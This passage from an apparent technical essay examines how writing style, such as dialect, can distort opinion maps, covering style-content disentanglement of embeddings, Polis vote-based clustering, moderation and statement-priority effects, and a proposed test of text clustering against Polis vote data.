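Instead of removing a direction, a neural network can learn to split each embedding into a content part and a style part, and the map can then use the content part alone. Wibisono and Wang train such a network with four losses:

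- The reconstruction loss is low when the two parts together can rebuild the original embedding.
- The content loss is low when texts with the same content have similar content parts.
- The style loss is low when texts in the same style have similar style parts.
- The independence loss is low when any content part can occur with any style part.

Each of the first three losses prevents a different failure. Without the reconstruction loss, the network could give every comment the same two vectors and satisfy the content and style losses perfectly. The content loss keeps Billy's dialect out of the part he shares with Ann, and the style loss keeps stance out of the part Ann shares with Clare. Wibisono and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, the separation is perfect if all three losses reach zero. They add that the losses won't reach zero in real training, but small losses can still give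 a good separation.

The test on food and drink reviews measured how much content remained in the style part. An opinion map needs a content part without style. It also needs the distances between content parts to reflect how far people disagree, which none of the four losses directly requires. Two opposing comments can therefore have different content parts that lie very close together.

The training data is the larger obstacle, because the network needs pairs of comments like Ann's and Billy's, and examples of each style with every kind of content. The style labels may also need to be broader, since Wibisono and Wang report that a version for news headlines failed when its labels covered too narrow a range.

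Some features of writing may be inseparable from opinion. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) gives the example of a passage's ideological orientation, which nobody can change without also changing its rhetoric, framing and substance. If opponents of the fare rise call it a "tax on workers" and supporters call it an "investment in evening buses", these phrases are partly style and partly argument. Dialect is easier to separate from opinion because Billy could use the same dialect to argue for either side.

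## Grouping participants by their votes instead of their text

Polis groups participants by their votes on one another's short statements, so a participant's writing style doesn't directly affect their position. Style can still influence which statements people get to vote on and how they vote.

### From votes to groups

The method, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*, has six main steps:

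1. The organiser, or convener, writes a prompt and some opening statements, known as seeds.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit short statements of their own.
3. The software records the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0.
4. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
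5. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each row to two numbers, which give the participant's position on a map.
6. K-means groups these positions into two, three, four and five groups. The software picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group.

These calculations don't use the wording of participants' opinions. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says on its page *Polis Opinion Matrix* that the clustering involves no natural language processing. Small and colleagues report that the software worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes.

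### Four participants and four statements

Suppose Ann, Billy and Clare take part, along with Euan, who writes in Billy's dialect but supports the fare rise. Suppose also that the seven-vote minimum doesn't apply.

| | The fare should not go up | Evening buses are worth a higher fare | Under-18s should travel free | The number 14 should get any extra money first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
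| Billy | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clare | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euan | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

PCA first subtracts each column's average. Everyone agrees about under-18s, so that column becomes all zeros and doesn't affect the map. The first two columns are mirror images, and together they form the axis along which people differ most, which accounts for 80% of the variance. The last column accounts for the other 20%.

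Ann and Billy are both at (1.41, 0), Clare is at (−1.41, 1) and Euan is at (−1.41, −1). K-means with two groups puts Ann with Billy and Clare with Euan. The dialect that Billy and Euan share has no effect because it isn't in the matrix.

Missing votes complicate this. If Billy never saw the second statement, the software would give him the average of the other three votes, 0.33. His position on the first axis would then be 0.79, compared with Ann's 1.61. To compensate, Polis multiplies each position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the participant voted on. This would move Billy out to 0.91. He would stay in Ann's group but look less firmly opposed than she does.

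Most cells in a real vote matrix are empty. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, the median number of statements was 128 and the median number of votes per participant was 32.5. A conversation with both of those values would have votes in about a quarter of its cells. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) points out that filling in the missing votes may be problematic in a democracy, because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them.

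Even so, grouping participants by their votes avoids several problems. Only 15.8% of participants in Gelauff's data wrote a statement, so most had no writing style for the software to pick up. A participant's position also doesn't depend on how long their comments are or whether an embedding model cut off the end.

Small and colleagues advise conveners against narrow yes-or-no questions, so the city should ask what needs to change about the buses, not just whether the fare should rise. They also say the method needs dozens of participants and tens of statements.

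### Who writes the statements and who sees them

Billy can vote only on the statements that Polis shows him. If nobody has written his reason for opposing the rise, he has to submit it himself, and a moderator may have to accept it before anyone else can vote on it.

Gelauff's data, which covers 43,542 statements and about 6.5 million votes from exports found by searching the web, shows how much the convener shapes this supply of statements. The median convener wrote 23 seeds before the conversation opened, and seeds made up 17.6% of all statements in the median conversation. Early participants see little besides seeds, which Small and colleagues say help set the tenor. If officials write all the seeds in formal English, people who write like Billy may decide that the conversation isn't for them, though Gelauff didn't test this.

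The table shows what happened to participants' own statements. Gelauff calls a conversation exhaustible if people tended to vote on most of the statements available to them, and open-ended otherwise. A statement counts as seen if someone other than its author voted on it.

| | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements seen by others, all conversations pooled | 40.4% | 45.8% |
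| Statements seen by others, median conversation | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| Statements rejected, all conversations pooled | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Statements rejected, median conversation | 14.0% | 30.1% |
| Share of available statements the median participant voted on | 93% | 15% |

In a typical conversation, nearly nine in ten submitted statements reached another voter, but across all conversations fewer than half did. The low overall share must therefore come mainly from conversations with very large numbers of statements.

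Moderators can reject a statement for being unclear, one of the reasons Small and colleagues list for removals in a Taiwanese conversation about Uber. Gelauff looked at rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes from other people. Compared with other statements in the same conversation, they had 9.3 percentage points less agreement and 6.7 points more passes, but not significantly more disagreement. So moderators don't seem to have removed mainly unpopular opinions. People may have passed because the statements were off topic or hard to follow. A moderator who doesn't know the dialect could also find "They shouldnae be puttin it up" hard to follow.

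Participants don't find out whether a moderator rejected their statement. Conveners can't edit a statement, so to fix its wording they have to reject it and submit a new version. Gelauff found signs that conveners do this. Of the statements they added during a conversation, 9.8% closely resembled one that a participant had already written, while only 0.2% resembled one written later. A convener who fixed Billy's statement this way would keep his point but remove his wording.

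Gelauff did not classify statements by style, so the study can't show whether moderators reject nonstandard writing more often. Researchers could check this, because the exports include rejected statements. Software may also take over some moderation. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explores using language models for moderation and other tasks, in pilot experiments with Claude. A model that misreads dialect could then keep a statement out before anyone votes on it.

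### When voters don't understand a statement

After moderation, Polis decides which statement to show next by drawing at random, with better odds for statements that have a higher priority. Gelauff gives the formula as

priority = [(1 − p)(1 + E) · a · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes so far, and E measures how strongly the statement separates participants on the map. The smoothed shares of passes and agreements are p = (passes + 1)/(S + 2) and a = (agreements + 1)/(S + 2). The last factor favours new statements.

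Suppose five people vote on Ann's statement and all agree. Five also vote on Billy's version of the same point, but only two agree, and three pass because they can't follow the dialect. With equal E, (1 − p)a is 36/49 for Ann's statement and 9/49 for Billy's, so Ann's has 16 times the priority. Three confused voters can mean a long wait before other participants see Billy's statement.

The formula also favours agreement over disagreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejects. Gelauff reports that Polis gave every statement the same priority until January 2018, and did so again between March 2025 and July 2026 because of a bug.

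Difficulty with the language can also remove people from the map. A quarter of participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only 8.5% are known to have returned for a second. In the Uber conversation, only 1,238 of the nearly 2,000 participants met the seven-vote minimum. Many of the others probably lost interest, but people who read standard English slowly are also more likely to stop before the seventh statement. Neither study measured how often that happens.

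Some vote-based tools still use text to predict missing votes. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding. It combines language models with patterns in the existing votes to make these predictions, reportedly with 75% to 80% accuracy. If a statement's wording affects the language model's output, style could influence the predicted votes and, through them, the groups.

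### Whether fluent wording wins agreement

Small and colleagues noticed that framing mattered in the Uber conversation. Opponents of Uber tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. This is weak evidence about style, because the two statements make different claims and a person can consistently accept one and reject the other.

Gelauff's figures are weak evidence that polished wording alone doesn't win votes. Majorities agreed with 70.1% of the conveners' opening seed statements and 84.2% of the participants' approved statements. If professional wording had a large effect, one might expect the seeds to do better. But conveners may choose divisive statements on purpose, and moderators had already removed some of the participants' statements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

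A randomised experiment could measure whether writing a claim in dialect changes how people vote on it. The convener would write 20 claims in both dialect and standard English, and speakers of the dialect would check that each pair matches in meaning. Participants would be randomly assigned to one of two conversations and asked to vote on all 20 claims. The first conversation would present ten claims in dialect and ten in standard English, and the second would swap the versions. With 80 votes on each version, about as many as the median statement receives, the standard error of the difference in agreement between the two versions of a claim would be about 8 percentage points. For the average difference across all 20 claims, it would be about 2 points, if the votes are treated as independent.

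The analysis should count passes separately from disagreements. More passes on the dialect versions would suggest that voters didn't understand them, while more disagreements would suggest that the wording itself reduced support or that voters misread the claim.

### People far from the centre of their group

Even with perfect votes, the groups may represent some people badly. Grossi questions the use of k-means because it minimises the total squared distance between participants and the centres of their groups, which can still leave some individuals far from their group's centre.

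Suppose a group has 100 members, with 90 at position 10 on an axis and 10 at position 6. The centre is at 9.6, which is 0.4 from the majority and 3.6 from the minority. The statements that Polis picks to represent the group may also leave the minority out. Small and colleagues measure how well a statement represents a group with the ratio

R = P(agree, inside the group) / P(agree, outside it)

where each P is (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2). If the 90 agree with a statement, the 10 disagree, and 20 of 100 outsiders agree, R is 0.89/0.21, or about 4.3. The statement would look typical of the group even though the 10 all reject it. If those 10 are dialect speakers with their own view of the buses, voting has protected them from being grouped by their wording but not from being outnumbered.

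Reducing the matrix to two dimensions can also hide a minority view. Polis forms its groups from only two axes, which captured 22% and 6.2% of the variance in the Uber conversation. An issue that divides only a few people may have little effect on either axis.

Grossi suggests clustering methods with fairer objectives and describes alternatives that don't use groups. One is to pick a fixed number of statements so that as many participants as possible agree with at least one. There is some evidence that people prefer such methods. In a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff summarises, participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by the one from Polis.

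### Why the exported groups can't be rebuilt

Gelauff could not recover the groups from the exports because each update builds on the last and the exports keep only the final state. The software also adopts a new number of groups only after it has come out best four times in a row, so the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived can affect the result.

Random starting points aren't the main cause, since the groupings were identical in 97.8% of cases when Gelauff repeated the calculation with six different starts for each of 180 conversations. Rejected statements may matter more. The collected exports contain 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected. Polis ignores those votes once the statement is removed, but they may already have influenced how the final groups formed.

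Polis reported two groups in 74.6% of conversations, while Gelauff's recalculation from the final votes found two in 62.5%. Polis can't place everyone in a single group, even when nearly everyone agrees. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes, and researchers who want to compare text groups with vote groups should do the same.

### Topic clusters in Polis 2.0

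The newer Polis pipeline embeds text and uses EVoC to cluster statements, not participants. The notebook *Polis 2.0 Pipeline* runs code from a modified copy of the Polis repository, so conveners may be using a different version.

The notebook doesn't include the embedding model's name, but the file it downloads is 90.9 MB. At the usual four bytes per parameter, the model has about 23 million parameters, which makes it small. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, small embedding models lost much more accuracy on some nonstandard varieties than the two large models did.

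A style confound here could put Billy's statement about the fare under a different topic from Ann's. Billy's position among the participants wouldn't change, because it depends on his votes. But an official who reads the results topic by topic would find one objection split in two, and might underestimate how often people raised it.

Insensitivity to stance does no harm in this part of Polis, though it is a serious fault in an opinion map. A topic cluster about fares should contain both Ann's statement and Clare's, and the votes show who agrees with each.

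### Using votes to test text clusters

Polis data could also show whether text clustering separates statements that voters treat as equivalent. The Computational Democracy Project maintains an open data repository, and the test could run as follows:

1. Remove rejected statements and those that only describe the voter, such as "I own a car". Also remove authors' votes on their own statements, which Polis automatically records as agreement.
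2. Have people who know the relevant dialects find pairs of statements that make the same claim, without seeing the votes or clusters.
3. For each pair, compute the correlation between the votes of everyone who voted on both statements, and keep the pairs with a high correlation.
4. Sort these pairs into those written in the same style and those written in different styles.
5. Embed and cluster all the statements, and count how often each kind of pair ends up in different clusters.

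Suppose 50 people voted on both Ann's statement and Billy's. If 24 agreed with both, 20 disagreed with both, and 3 agreed only with each one, the correlation is

(24 × 20 − 3 × 3) / √(27 × 23 × 27 × 23) = 0.76

Voters treated the two statements as similar, but the human check in step 2 is still necessary because votes on different claims can be correlated. For example, people who oppose the fare rise may also want free travel for under-18s, but a text clustering should separate those two points.

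If clustering separates 40 of 100 different-style pairs but only 15 of 100 same-style pairs, style is the likely reason for the gap. The analyst should repeat the clustering with several random seeds and at each of EVoC's layers, since finer layers will separate more pairs of both kinds.

Finding enough shared voters is harder. Gelauff required at least ten when correlating statements, which is reasonable for averages over thousands of pairs but too few for a single pair. With ten shared voters, two unrelated statements would show a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. With 50, the one-in-twenty threshold falls to 0.28. But if 332 people take part and each statement gets 79 votes at random, two statements will share only about 19 voters. Voters overlap far more in exhaustible conversations, although these averaged only 38 approved participant statements,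 compared with 193 in open-ended ones.

The available conversations also limit which styles researchers can test. Of the 82 conversations whose country Gelauff could identify, 22 were from Slovakia, 12 from the United States and 3 from the United Kingdom. Informal English and misspellings are probably common enough to study, but Glasgow dialect may not be.

The same exports could be used to group participants twice, once by their votes and once by the text of their statements. If the two groupings matched well for people who write standard English but poorly for others, that would suggest that writing style was distorting the text-based grouping. Gelauff's study doesn't include this comparison, and few participants wrote enough to make it reliable, since at least 90% submitted no more than one statement.

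Requiring a high vote correlation could also make text clustering look better than it is. If voters didn't understand Billy's statement, many would pass, the votes on it would correlate less with the votes on Ann's, and researchers would drop the pair from the test. The remaining dialect statements would be the ones voters found easiest to understand, and probably the easiest for an embedding model too. Researchers should therefore report the rejected pairs separately, with the share of voters who passed on each version.
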